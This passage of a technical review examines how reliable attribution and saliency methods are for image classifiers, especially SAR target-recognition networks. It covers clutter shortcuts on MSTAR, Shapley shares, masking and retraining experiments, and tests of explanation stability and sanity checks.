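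Suppose two networks use only one feature, the brightness of one patch, which is 0.5 in the chip and 0 in the baseline. Both give "truck" a score of 0.2 when the brightness is 0 and 0.6 when it is 0.5, so completeness requires an importance of 0.4 in both cases. But when the patch gets slightly brighter, the first network's score rises to 0.65 and the second's falls to 0.50. A user therefore can't predict from the importance value which way the score will move.

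Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem is general. A user has to decide between two hypotheses about how the score behaves near the feature's current value, for example that it rises or that it falls. Specificity is the chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true. For any decision rule based only on the attribution, the guaranteed values satisfy:

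$$\text{Specificity} \le 1 - \text{Sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 on both, which already reaches this limit, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than guessing.

This result describes the worst case among all the models that a flexible type of network could represent. Networks trained on real data might behave better, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. On three sets of small images, they changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether attributions predicted the model's response. SHAP, integrated gradients, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME all did about as well as guessing. On tables of numbers, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better.

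Testing single pixels is harsh, since most people reading a heat map care about whole regions. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that are not complete, such as Grad-CAM and occlusion. In the one-patch example, the value of 0.4 does have a correct causal interpretation, because it is exactly how far the score would fall if the baseline replaced the patch. That interpretation usually fails when many features interact.

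Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and answering it by running the network repeatedly. Suppose the score can't change faster than a known rate $L$. A user wants to know whether changing a feature by up to $\delta$ can move the score by at least $\varepsilon$. After $n$ random changes, the chance of detecting such an effect is at least:

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

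With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs give $1 - 0.6^5$, or about 92%, and the test never raises a false alarm. But ten pixels that can change independently need about 20,000 runs for a similar result, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

Researchers can avoid this growth by treating the target, clutter and shadow in a SAR chip as three whole units. Each unit is either visible or hidden, which gives only eight combinations, so researchers can test them all.

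### Dividing the score between target, clutter and shadow

The Shapley value, which KernelSHAP approximates for superpixels, can be calculated exactly for three regions. Let $v(S)$ be the class score when only the regions in $S$ are visible and a baseline replaces the others. The value of region $i$ is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

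$N$ is the set of all three regions, and $|S|$ is the number of regions in $S$. The term in brackets is the rise in the score when region $i$ joins those already visible. The fraction in front weights each rise by the share of possible orders in which it occurs.

This example uses invented raw scores, from before the network converts them into probabilities. A chip with everything hidden scores 0. The target alone scores 4, the clutter alone 3 and the shadow alone 1. The target with the clutter scores 9, the target with the shadow 6, and the clutter with the shadow 4. All three together score 10. Each row of the table reveals the regions in a different order.

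| Order | Added by target | Added by clutter | Added by shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, clutter, shadow | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Target, shadow, clutter | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Clutter, target, shadow | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Clutter, shadow, target | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Shadow, target, clutter | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Shadow, clutter, target | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **5.17** | **3.67** | **1.17** |

The averages add up to 10 apart from rounding, and the clutter's share is about 37%, which is not the effect of any single intervention. Hiding the clutter in the full chip lowers the score from 10 to 6, a fall of 40%, while the clutter alone produces 30% of the full score. The 40% figure is the relevant one for an assessor who wants to know what happens when the clutter disappears.

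A region's effect on the score can also depend on which other regions are visible. The target and clutter score 9 together, but their separate scores add up to 7, so the pair has a bonus of 2. The bonus is 1 when the shadow is already visible, which makes the average 1.5. The same calculation for the clutter and shadow gives −0.5 because part of their evidence overlaps.

### Clutter shares in eight networks

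Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, applied this calculation to eight networks trained on MSTAR. They took the vehicle and shadow outlines from SARbake, a set computed from three-dimensional models of the vehicles. They filled hidden regions with faint random noise because zeros would have looked too much like a shadow. The table gives each region's share of the total, averaged over five training runs.

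| Network | Clutter | Target | Shadow | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 27.1% | 53.2% | 19.7% | 97.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 31.0% | 40.8% | 28.2% | 92.8% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 33.3% | 38.2% | 28.6% | 93.1% |
| MVGGNet | 34.2% | 33.0% | 32.8% | 95.8% |
| A-ConvNet | 35.9% | 44.5% | 19.6% | 95.7% |
| ResNet50 | 37.8% | 36.5% | 25.7% | 98.0% |
| ResNet34 | 39.4% | 34.5% | 26.1% | 95.8% |
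| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 49.7% | 27.4% | 23.0% | 98.2% |

Clutter had the largest share in four of the eight networks. The most accurate network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, also used clutter the most, so a developer who chose by accuracy would have picked the network that depended least on the vehicle.

All of MSTAR's vehicles stood on flat grassland, but vegetation reflects radar differently depending on its height, density and moisture. Li and colleagues found that each class had its own typical signal-to-clutter ratio, which compares the average brightness of the vehicle with that of its surroundings. The pattern was similar in the training and test chips, so a network could use it as a clue. For the four classes with the lowest ratios, the vehicle made a negative net contribution to A-ConvNet's score for the correct class.

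To test whether this ratio mattered, the team changed it at random so that it no longer predicted the class. They multiplied the clutter in each chip by:

$$\alpha = 10^{(\mathrm{SCR}-\mathrm{SCR}')/20}$$

SCR is a chip's original ratio in decibels, and SCR′ is a new one drawn at random, for example between 11 and 14. If the ratio changes from 17 to 12, the clutter becomes about 1.8 times brighter. Clutter shares fell after this change, which is good evidence that brightness was one of the cues. But the larger networks still relied heavily on the clutter. Li and colleagues think these networks had memorised its texture, which stays the same when every clutter pixel is multiplied by the same number.

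"Non-causality" in the study's title means that the clutter isn't part of the vehicle, even though it affected the network's output. The shares are approximate because some SARbake outlines don't exactly match the vehicle in the image, and because filling regions with noise produces images unlike those the network was trained on.

### Masking a trained network

Doubts about MSTAR's backgrounds are much older than deep learning. According to Shaya's review, Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several ATR methods scored highly by exploiting clutter shared between the training and test images. In 2018, Zhou, Wang and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone, and its accuracy exceeded 40%, compared with 10% for guessing.

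In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues instead took a network trained on whole chips and blacked out every combination of the three regions in the test chips.

| Visible regions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 98% |
| Target and clutter | 65% |
| Target | 34% |
| Target and shadow | 33% |
| Shadow and clutter | 27% |
| Clutter | 23% |
| Shadow | 16% |

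The Shapley formula also works on these accuracies. Assuming the network scores 10% with everything hidden, the target gets 47% of the total, the clutter 38% and the shadow 15%. These shares are close to those Li and colleagues found for A-ConvNet, even though Belloni and colleagues used a different network, black masks and accuracy instead of class scores.

Accuracy varied widely between vehicles, which the averages don't show. The network recognised 99% of ZSU anti-aircraft guns from the target alone, but only 6% of BTR70s. With only the clutter visible, it labelled 70% of the BTR70s correctly. It also labelled 97% of ZIL trucks correctly from clutter alone, but Belloni and colleagues suggest that "ZIL" may have been its default answer when it was unsure. If so, the 97% is weak evidence that the network recognised the trucks from their surroundings.

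Blacking out only the shadow of the D7 bulldozer cut accuracy from 100% to 15%, but blacking out the clutter as well brought it back up to 88%, so the fall to 15% can't be due only to the loss of the shadow. Black clutter also hides the shadow's edge, because the shadow is already dark. The test may therefore underestimate how much the network uses the shadow's shape.

Attribution maps have led to contradictory conclusions about whether MSTAR classifiers rely on clutter. Shaya reports that in 2018 Heiligers and Huizing used Grad-CAM on a network with 97.6% accuracy and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten classes. *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022) used three kinds of map and concluded that clutter played no role in its network's decisions. The two networks may have differed, but a map that puts little weight on clutter is weak evidence that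 clutter played no role, since the method may have missed the clutter's effect.

### Training without the vehicle

Shaya's study measured how much information the background contains in both MSTAR and the newer ATRNet-STAR. It used ConvNeXt-Small, a modern network that had first learned from ordinary photographs, and trained it separately on four versions of the chips:

- **Full:** the whole chip.
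- **Background only:** a square around the vehicle set to zero.
- **Target only:** everything outside such a square set to zero.
- **Mask position only:** a map of where the square is, with no radar image at all.

The square was the same size for every vehicle in a given test, so it couldn't reveal how big the vehicle was. The mask-position version was a control for ATRNet-STAR, where the vehicles sit off-centre and their position might indicate the class. Each network was trained and tested on the same version of the chips. The results are averages over three training runs.

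| Input | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Target only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Mask position only | Not tested | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Guessing | 10.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, the background-only chips had a square 96 pixels wide removed, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide around the edge. The network still identified the vehicle almost three times out of four. Removing a smaller square, 64 pixels wide, gave only slightly higher accuracy, at 74.9%, so the useful information was spread across the clutter. A small network not pretrained on photographs reached 61.8% with the larger square removed, which shows that the effect doesn't depend on one kind of network.

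A square might leave out the end of a long shadow, or echoes that bounced between the vehicle and the ground, so the "background" could still contain genuine traces of the vehicle. But the smaller square would leave out much more of these traces than the larger one, and accuracy differed by less than two percentage points between the two, so the traces probably explain only a small part of the 73.3%.

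ATRNet-STAR covers five scenes, but its standard test splits the chips at random. Shaya warns that chips of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, and a random split can put one in the training set and the other in the test set. A network could then recognise almost the same patch of ground it saw in training. This probably contributed to the 63.3%, and it would also inflate scores on full chips.

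### Reliance and available information

With the vehicle hidden, Belloni and colleagues measured 27% accuracy on MSTAR, while Shaya measured 73.3%. The experiments differed in their networks, masks and research questions.

Masking part of the input to a trained network measures how much the network relies on that part, although the mask itself can also disturb the network. Training a new network on masked chips, as ROAR does, instead measures how much information is still available in them, because the new network can learn cues that one trained on full chips would have ignored.

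Accuracy was 73.3% on the background alone and 98.5% on the target alone, so either region is often enough to classify a chip. An ordinary MSTAR network, trained on full chips, could rely on the vehicle, the background or both, and its accuracy alone can't show which. The 73.3% therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of such a network's accuracy comes from the background. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a related result, that equally good models can rank correlated, interchangeable features in opposite orders.

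Developers need both tests. If a background-only network does no better than guessing, the backgrounds probably contain little information that a network of that kind could exploit. If it does well, developers should replace the clutter in the finished network's inputs to find out whether that network uses the background. They should replace it with several realistic backgrounds rather than black masks, because of the problems described above.

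### What happens in new scenes

ATRNet-STAR's scene-change test, which uses two plain scenes for training and three cluttered scenes for testing, gives more direct evidence of harm. The full-chip network's accuracy fell from 96.8% on held-out chips from the training scenes to 22.8% in the new scenes.

The target-only network reached 30.8% in the new scenes, eight percentage points more, and did better in all three even though it had less of each image to work with. What the background-only network had learned about the ground was almost useless in the new scenes. It fell from 75.6% in the training scenes to 6.9%, barely above the 5.2% achievable from the position of the mask.

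The most likely explanation is that the full-chip network had learned to associate vehicles with patches of ground, which caused errors in new places. Alternatively, unfamiliar clutter may have disrupted its classifications even where it hadn't learned to rely on clutter. Training on full chips and swapping only the test backgrounds would help to distinguish these explanations. The background is only part of the problem in either case, because the target-only network still got more than two thirds of the vehicles wrong.

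Removing the background can also make it look more useful than it is, if the mask damages the target. *IRASNet* reports a test on SAMPLE in which networks trained on synthetic chips and then classified measured ones. A ResNet reached 93.8% accuracy on whole chips but 70.1% when an algorithm had removed everything except the vehicle and its shadow. On chips with unfamiliar clutter, the figures were 87.7% and 58.8%. The algorithm could lose parts of the vehicle and shadow when they did not stand out from the ground. Shaya's squares were much cruder, but they kept the whole vehicle and some of the ground around it.

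### A radar foundation model

A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data before developers adapt it to a particular task. SARATR-X, a foundation model for radar, learned by filling in hidden parts of about 180,000 SAR images, so one might expect it to find better vehicle features than a network first trained on photographs.

Shaya gave SARATR-X the same tests. On full chips it matched ConvNeXt, with 99.1% on MSTAR and 91.3% on ATRNet-STAR. With the vehicle removed, it reached 79.2% and 67.5%, about six and four percentage points more than ConvNeXt, and it was ahead in every training run. Shaya suggests, without having tested it, that filling in missing parts of radar images teaches a network a lot about the texture of the ground.

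Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies on the background more than ConvNeXt does. The experiment shows only that SARATR-X can get more information from the background when nothing else is available. The version trained on full chips may not use that ability. The scene-change results fit Shaya's conclusion but don't prove it. Keeping only the target improved SARATR-X from 16.8% to 26.1%, a gain of 9.3 percentage points, compared with 8.0 for ConvNeXt. The study covered only one radar foundation model and one way of adapting it, but pre-training on radar didn't remove the problem in that case.

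### A shortcut with no location

Some shortcuts are not confined to one part of the image. Shaya found one that involves the depression angle, which affects the shadow's length, the amount of layover and the brightest parts of the vehicle.

The first experiment gave every class the same number of chips and tested networks at angles they had not trained on. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Spreading the same number of chips over more angles didn't help.

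The second experiment imitated an incomplete reference library. Thirty of the 40 vehicle classes had training chips at both 15° and 60°, while the other ten had them only at 15°. The total number of chips per class stayed the same. On test chips taken at 60°, accuracy for the ten incomplete classes was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no class had training chips at 60°. Including 60° chips for the other 30 classes had made the network worse at recognising these ten.

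The network assigned 89.5% of the chips from incomplete classes to one of the 30 complete classes, compared with 75% for random guessing. Shaya explains that the network had learned to treat the appearance of a 60° image as a sign that the vehicle belonged to one of the classes it had been trained on at that angle. Its accuracy on the 30 complete classes was 68.6%, so a user might have thought it could handle that angle.

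An attribution map would be a poor way to discover this. It might highlight the vehicle's brightest points, and those points may have affected the score. But it would not show whether the network was responding to the vehicle's shape or to the steepness of the view, because the same pixels contain both. Shaya revealed the shortcut by changing which classes had training chips at which angle. An operator can guard against it without a heat map, because the radar's angle is known. Shaya suggests sending a detection to an analyst when the reference library has no images of a candidate vehicle near that angle.

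### Is the shadow legitimate evidence?

A shadow lies outside the vehicle, but the vehicle's height and shape determine it, together with the radar angle, so it isn't a shortcut like the grass. If the same truck moves to another flat field, its shadow should keep much the same shape, while the texture of the grass around it may change completely.

Shadows can also be very informative. Heiligers and Huizing reported 77.0% accuracy on MSTAR from the shadow alone and 97.2% from the target alone. In the masking test by Belloni and colleagues, the network recognised 80% of the D7 bulldozers with only their shadows visible. *IRASNet* keeps the shadow while suppressing clutter, because using both target and shadow improves recognition.

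A safety assessor should therefore not count weight on the shadow as a fault. But the shadow is not fully dependable, because a slope changes its length and a wall or another vehicle can cover part of it. A network that needs a clear shadow may work well in an open field and fail in a town. A test that disturbs only the shadow could measure this limit on where people can safely use the network.

Parts of the clutter can also be legitimate evidence. Indirect echoes, like those that produce the ghost gun barrels, can appear beside the vehicle in the image, and Belloni and colleagues point out that they contain information about the height of the vehicle's parts. An outline drawn from a three-dimensional model leaves these echoes in the clutter region, so a map that correctly highlighted them would look wrong. Some of the clutter share that Li and colleagues measured may therefore have come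 from the vehicle.

Belloni and colleagues couldn't tell how much of their network's reliance on clutter came from such echoes and how much from the background correlation in MSTAR. They proposed repeating the test on a dataset without that correlation. One could also keep a narrow band of ground around each vehicle and replace everything beyond it. If the label stayed the same, the distant clutter was not essential.

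### Changing the pixels or changing the scene

Most of these experiments edit a finished image. An edit can show how a network responds to changed pixels, but it may not show how it would respond to a real change on the ground.

If a tank's label seems to depend on its gun barrel, a researcher can black out the bright line where the barrel appears in the radar image. But this edit leaves the barrel's shadow and any ghost barrels from indirect echoes, and it adds a black strip that no radar would have recorded. Removing the real barrel and repeating the radar pass would also remove the shadow and the ghost barrels, and might reveal parts of the tank or the ground behind the barrel.

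Covering the barrel with a black strip in the image and removing it from the actual tank can have opposite effects on the label. The label might stay the same when the barrel is covered because the network uses the barrel's shadow, but change when the barrel and its shadow are both gone. Or the strip itself might change the label, even though the network would still label a tank without a barrel correctly.

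The brightness adjustment that Li and colleagues used multiplies every clutter pixel by the same number. Rain can also make the ground reflect more strongly, but it changes the texture and the echoes between the ground and the vehicle too. The adjustment therefore shows that networks use the brightness of the clutter, but not how they would perform on wet grass.

As a compromise, researchers could delete the barrel from a three-dimensional model of the tank, like the models used to make SAMPLE's synthetic images, and simulate a new radar image with the correct shadow and indirect echoes. The result would depend on the simulation's accuracy, so they would first have to check that the network responds similarly to simulated and measured images of the intact tank.

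Physical changes cost less to make on scale models than on full-sized tanks. Belloni and colleagues also used a Cranfield University dataset of model military vehicles about 1.6 metres long. The training images showed the turrets turned 45° or 90° to either side, and the test images showed them straight ahead or turned by 30°. The better of their two networks still recognised 92% of the vehicles despite the new turret positions. However, the turrets were plastic and reflected the radar less clearly than metal would, so the test may have been easier than it would be with real tanks.

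ATRNet-STAR includes images of many of its vehicles in more than one real scene, so the shadows and indirect echoes are genuine. This makes it better evidence about fielded performance than images made by pasting a vehicle onto another background. But a new scene changes many things at once, including nearby buildings and trees, so researchers can't tell which change caused a fall in accuracy. To find out, they would have to image the same vehicle at the same angle and change one part of its surroundings at a time.

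## Does the explanation stay the same when nothing important has changed?

Explanations often change even when nothing important has. Researchers test stability by running an explanation method twice on one image, adding slight noise to the image, retraining the network or switching to another explanation method. Each test finds different problems, so "stable" means little unless the researcher says which test the method passed. Even a perfectly stable explanation map may contain no information about the network. A changed map isn't always a fault, because a correct map of a radar image may have to change when the vehicle turns by only a few degrees.

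| Test | What changes | Typical measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated run | The method's random numbers | Overlap or distance between maps | Methods without randomness pass automatically |
| Slight noise | The image | Average sensitivity | The network's decision may change too |
| Retraining | The network's weights | Mean generalizability (MeGe) | The new network may use other evidence |
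| Another method | The definition of importance | Overlap between maps | Both methods may share an error |

### Measuring overlap

A simple way to compare two maps is to keep only the most important pixels of each and measure how far the two masks, $A$ and $B$, overlap. The usual formula is the same intersection over union that D-RISE uses for boxes:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

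Suppose each mask has ten pixels and the masks share six. Together they cover 10 + 10 − 6 = 14 pixels, so the IoU is 6/14, or 0.43. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019), Warnecke, Arp and colleagues divide the number of shared features by the number kept in each set, which would give 6/10, or 0.60, for the same masks.

Overlap scores also depend on the size of the masks. Two random masks that each cover 20% of an image have an IoU of about 0.11, but if each covers 60%, the IoU is about 0.43. An overlap score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the score expected by chance.

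### Repeated runs and slight noise

Warnecke and colleagues call a method stable if its most important features are nearly the same on every run. Gradient methods are always stable because they carry out a fixed sequence of calculations, but methods that sample at random may not be. When Warnecke and colleagues ran LEMNA, a relative of LIME, twice on the same PDF file, some of the most important features from one run had very little importance in the other.

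For object detectors, Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad describe a measure called convergence, the average distance between three maps of the same input. Using more samples makes the maps more alike. With RISE, using four times as many masks roughly halves the random error. Developers could also fix the random numbers so that the operator always sees the same map, but this only hides the error, so an assessor should test with different random numbers.

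For slight noise, one common form of average sensitivity is:

$$\mathrm{AS}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\left[\frac{\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|}{\|\phi(x)\|}\right]$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the map of image $x$, $\delta$ is a small random change to the image, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the overall size of a map. A value of 0.2 means the map typically changes by a fifth of its size, so lower values are better. The Sandia study used this kind of measure for its robustness scores.

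*CAMEO* (2026) reports a similar test of Grad-CAM on 3,000 skin images. The test added noise too faint to see and compared the maps before and after using structural similarity (SSIM), which measures how well local patterns match and equals 1 for identical maps. The average SSIM was 0.758, and 24.8% of the images fell below the chosen cut-off of 0.7. That percentage depends heavily on the cut-off. The median was 0.766, so a cut-off of 0.77 would have flagged more than half the images.

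The noise may also change the network's decision. If the score for "truck" falls from 0.95 to 0.60, a change in the map may be appropriate. Researchers should therefore report the change in the score alongside the change in the map.

### Retraining the network

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, split each dataset into five parts and trained five networks, each with a different part left out. For each image, they compared the map from the network that had not trained on it with the maps from the four that had. They compared only maps of the same image, because maps of different images can differ just from the object having moved.

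Their first measure, mean generalizability (MeGe), uses the image and network pairs in which both networks gave the correct label:

$$\mathrm{MeGe}=\frac{1}{1+\bar{\delta}}$$

$\bar{\delta}$ is the average distance between the two maps. Identical maps score 1, and an average distance of 0.25 gives 0.8.

Their other measure, relative consistency (ReCo), also uses pairs in which only one network was right. The maps should then differ, because the same explanation can't account for two different labels. ReCo looks for the distance $\gamma$ that best separates the two kinds of pair:

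$$\mathrm{ReCo}=\max_{\gamma}\big[P(\text{both right}\mid\delta\le\gamma)+P(\text{one right}\mid\delta>\gamma)-1\big]$$

For example, if both networks were right in 80% of the pairs with similar maps, and only one was right in 70% of the pairs with dissimilar maps, ReCo is 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5.

On photographs from 50 classes, RISE scored 0.66 on MeGe and 0.59 on ReCo, while SmoothGrad scored 0.36 and 0.02. The order of the methods is more trustworthy than the MeGe values. Fel and colleagues define distance as one minus the absolute rank correlation, so the distance can't exceed 1 and their formula should never give a MeGe below 0.5, yet SmoothGrad's is 0.36.

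They also warn that integrated gradients and Input×Gradient can get a better MeGe just because both methods multiply by the image, which stays the same when the network changes. On a SAR chip, the vehicle's bright reflections could make these maps look stable in the same way.

The type of network also mattered. Fel and colleagues trained 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can't change faster than their input, on small photographs. ReCo was higher for these networks than for ordinary networks of similar accuracy with SmoothGrad (0.90 versus 0.15) and plain gradients (0.81 versus 0.15), but lower with Grad-CAM++ (0.24 versus 0.49).

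A low score after retraining doesn't prove that the explanation method is at fault. Two networks trained on MSTAR may both be 99% accurate even if one relies on the vehicle's hull and the other on the grass around it, and correct explanation maps for them would differ. The test is still useful before a software update, because operators who have learned to read one version's maps may misread the next version's.

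### Switching to another method

Different methods often give different explanations for the same decision. Warnecke and colleagues compared six methods on four security systems and found that the top features differed considerably. For a system that detects vulnerable code, every method produced a different top ten.

In *Can We Trust Your Explanations?*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2020) applied five explanation methods to one Android app that a classifier had labelled malicious. Two of the explanations had no features in common. LIME counted the app's permission to read text messages as evidence for the label, while SHAP counted it as evidence against.

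Some disagreement between methods is legitimate, since integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide the same score differently even when both calculations are exact. But an operator who sees two conflicting maps can't tell whether the methods measure different things or one of the maps is wrong.

### A stable map can be useless

An edge detector, which ignores the network, produces the same map on every run and after every retraining, so it would score highly if stability were the only test.

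In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a check that an edge detector fails. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back towards the image, and made a new map after each step. A map that depends on what the network learned should change substantially.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it sends the gradient back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when all the network's weights were random, and they looked much like the edge detector's output.

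With integrated gradients and Input×Gradient, the result depended on whether the researchers kept the sign of each importance value when displaying the maps. When they kept it, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as they began scrambling the network's layers. With absolute values only, the correlation stayed high, and the outline of a bird was still visible after they had scrambled several blocks of layers. An analyst relying on such a map could mistake a scrambled network for a trained one.

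Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the training images. These networks could do no better than guessing on new images. The integrated gradients maps changed but still showed so much of the object's shape that an analyst might have accepted them.

*FedXCrop* (2026) repeated the weight-scrambling check on a network that identifies crop diseases, using 40 images of apple leaves. Scrambling the final classifier reduced the rank correlation to 0.39 for Grad-CAM but only to 0.75 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's correlation was still 0.81 after the last feature block was also scrambled, and dropped to 0.32 only when the scrambling reached earlier layers. Much of the SmoothGrad map therefore came from the image's structure rather than from what the classifier had learned.

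The choice of similarity measure can reverse the conclusion about whether an explanation is stable. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a medical-image transformer's built-in map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full scrambling, which suggests that almost nothing changed. But the overlap of the top 10% of patches fell to 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is a poor measure for smooth maps with only positive values. For example, two maps that give a pair of patches importances of (1.0, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.0) rank them in opposite order but have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

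### Criticism of the randomization check

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replaced the patches each method ranked highly with blurred ones and measured how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation did better on this test than plain gradients and integrated gradients. A method that does badly on the randomization check can therefore still do well on a faithfulness test.

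One is that the check rewards noise. For a small patch of two maps, $A$ and $B$, SSIM is:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=m\cdot\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+c}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+c}$$

The factor $m$ compares the average importance in the two patches and is at most 1. The fraction compares their patterns, using their covariance and variances, and $c$ is a small constant. If both maps are random noise, the covariance and the SSIM are both about zero, so a method that produced pure noise would get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy, which may partly explain why they do well.

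The other reason is that scrambling the upper layers leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a lake in the background, the lake can't affect the output, so a correct map should leave it unmarked before and after scrambling. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay dominant. If a neuron with random weights receives two groups of equally many signals, one five times stronger than the other, the weaker group has at most about a 6% chance of making the larger positive contribution. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a scrambled layer, so even their class scores may change little.

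Binder and colleagues conclude that the check should be pass or fail. It can show that scrambling affects a map, but not that the map that changes the most is the best one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also treats passing the check as necessary but not sufficient.

The result also depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built images with two objects and trained networks to classify one or the other. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the sanity check because its maps marked the relevant object and looked different from a random network's maps. When an image contains only one object, both a trained and a random network may respond mostly to that object. MSTAR chips have this problem because each has one bright vehicle in the middle.

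*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two fixes: averaging over repeated samples to reduce the effect of noise, and avoiding similarity measures like SSIM.

Explanation maps for detectors can also be difficult to compare by rank. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) scrambled the weights of driving networks. After full scrambling, the steering map still had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the original. For YOLOP, which detects objects and road areas, the scrambled maps became almost uniform, leaving no meaningful ranking to compare.

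### The chest X-ray study

In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) tested whether the choice of explanation method changes which network looks most stable. They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. They trained only the final classifier for the first ten rounds, then adjusted the rest of each network for ten more.

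The study compared each network's maps from round 8 with its maps from round 19, using Layer-CAM and Grad-CAM++. The overlap score is the IoU of the areas where importance exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study used only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly in both rounds, to exclude cases where a map changed because the predicted label did. The averages give rarer conditions more weight. The table also includes the correlation between the full maps, a secondary measure in the study.

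| Network | Overlap, Layer-CAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, Layer-CAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | **0.777** | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | **0.690** | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | **0.403** | **0.506** |

Measured by overlap, InceptionV3's explanations were the most stable with Layer-CAM, and DenseNet201's were the most stable with Grad-CAM++. The third model, ResNet50V2, came last with both methods. InceptionV3's lead with Layer-CAM was fragile because more than half the weight in the main result came from tuberculosis, which made up 4.2% of the test images. Without the extra weight for rare conditions, the lead was only 0.019.

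The reversal came from more than one condition, although the leading network changed only for pneumonia. InceptionV3's overlap fell for every condition, while DenseNet201's never fell by more than 0.034. With the study's weights, tuberculosis (from 0.775 to 0.688) and normal X-rays (from 0.806 to 0.622) account for about two thirds of InceptionV3's overall fall.

The choice of measure mattered more than the choice of method. ResNet50V2 ranked last on overlap but first on correlation under both methods. A low threshold can produce large masks that overlap even when the pattern inside them changes, which may be why InceptionV3 had the highest overlap but the lowest correlation.

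Something important may also have changed between the two rounds. InceptionV3's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.767 to 0.965, so the network had clearly learned something. Its maps may therefore have changed for good reason, even for images it had classified correctly in both rounds.

Elangovan and Ting answer three objections:

- **One well-chosen method is enough.** They reply that no agreed procedure exists for matching a method to a network, and that stability under one method doesn't imply stability under another. But they accept claims limited to a named method. An assessor approving one network with one fixed explanation method mainly needs to know how that combination behaves.
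- **Unstable maps are acceptable if the predictions stay accurate.** They reply that doctors need explanations they can trust, and that a map which moves while the diagnosis stays the same undermines that trust. This is a reason to investigate, but two different pieces of evidence can both support a correct diagnosis.
- **Methods measure different things, so they should disagree.** Elangovan and Ting agree, and say this is why nobody should make a general claim about stability from one method.

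The researchers recommend testing at least two explanation methods with different mathematical foundations and naming the method in regulatory submissions. But the two methods they used are closely related, since both build maps from gradients and feature maps, so the study doesn't show how the networks would rank with RISE or integrated gradients.

### When does agreement support trust?

If several explanation methods with different weaknesses mark the same part of a tank, their agreement is less likely to be an artefact of any one method. Schuster and Boge (2025) call such agreement explanatory robustness in *How can we trust opaque systems?* They argue that it supports trust only if each method is also reliable on its own.

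Their test of a single method has two parts. Let $z$ be an image together with the network's output, $X(z)$ the explanation, and $d'$ and $d$ the distances between cases and between explanations:

$$d'(z_i,z_j)<\varepsilon \Rightarrow d\big(X(z_i),X(z_j)\big)<\delta$$

$$d'(z_i,z_j)>\varepsilon' \Rightarrow d\big(X(z_i),X(z_j)\big)>\delta'$$

Similar cases should get similar explanations, and clearly different cases should get different ones. The user has to choose the limits $\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon'$, $\delta$ and $\delta'$ for the task. Schuster and Boge allow exceptions to the second rule, because two different images may deserve the same explanation. They apply the same two rules to similar and different networks, which makes the randomization check a special case.

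An edge detector may pass the first rule, but it fails the rule for different networks. Without that rule, two edge detectors would agree perfectly, and their agreement could be mistaken for evidence.

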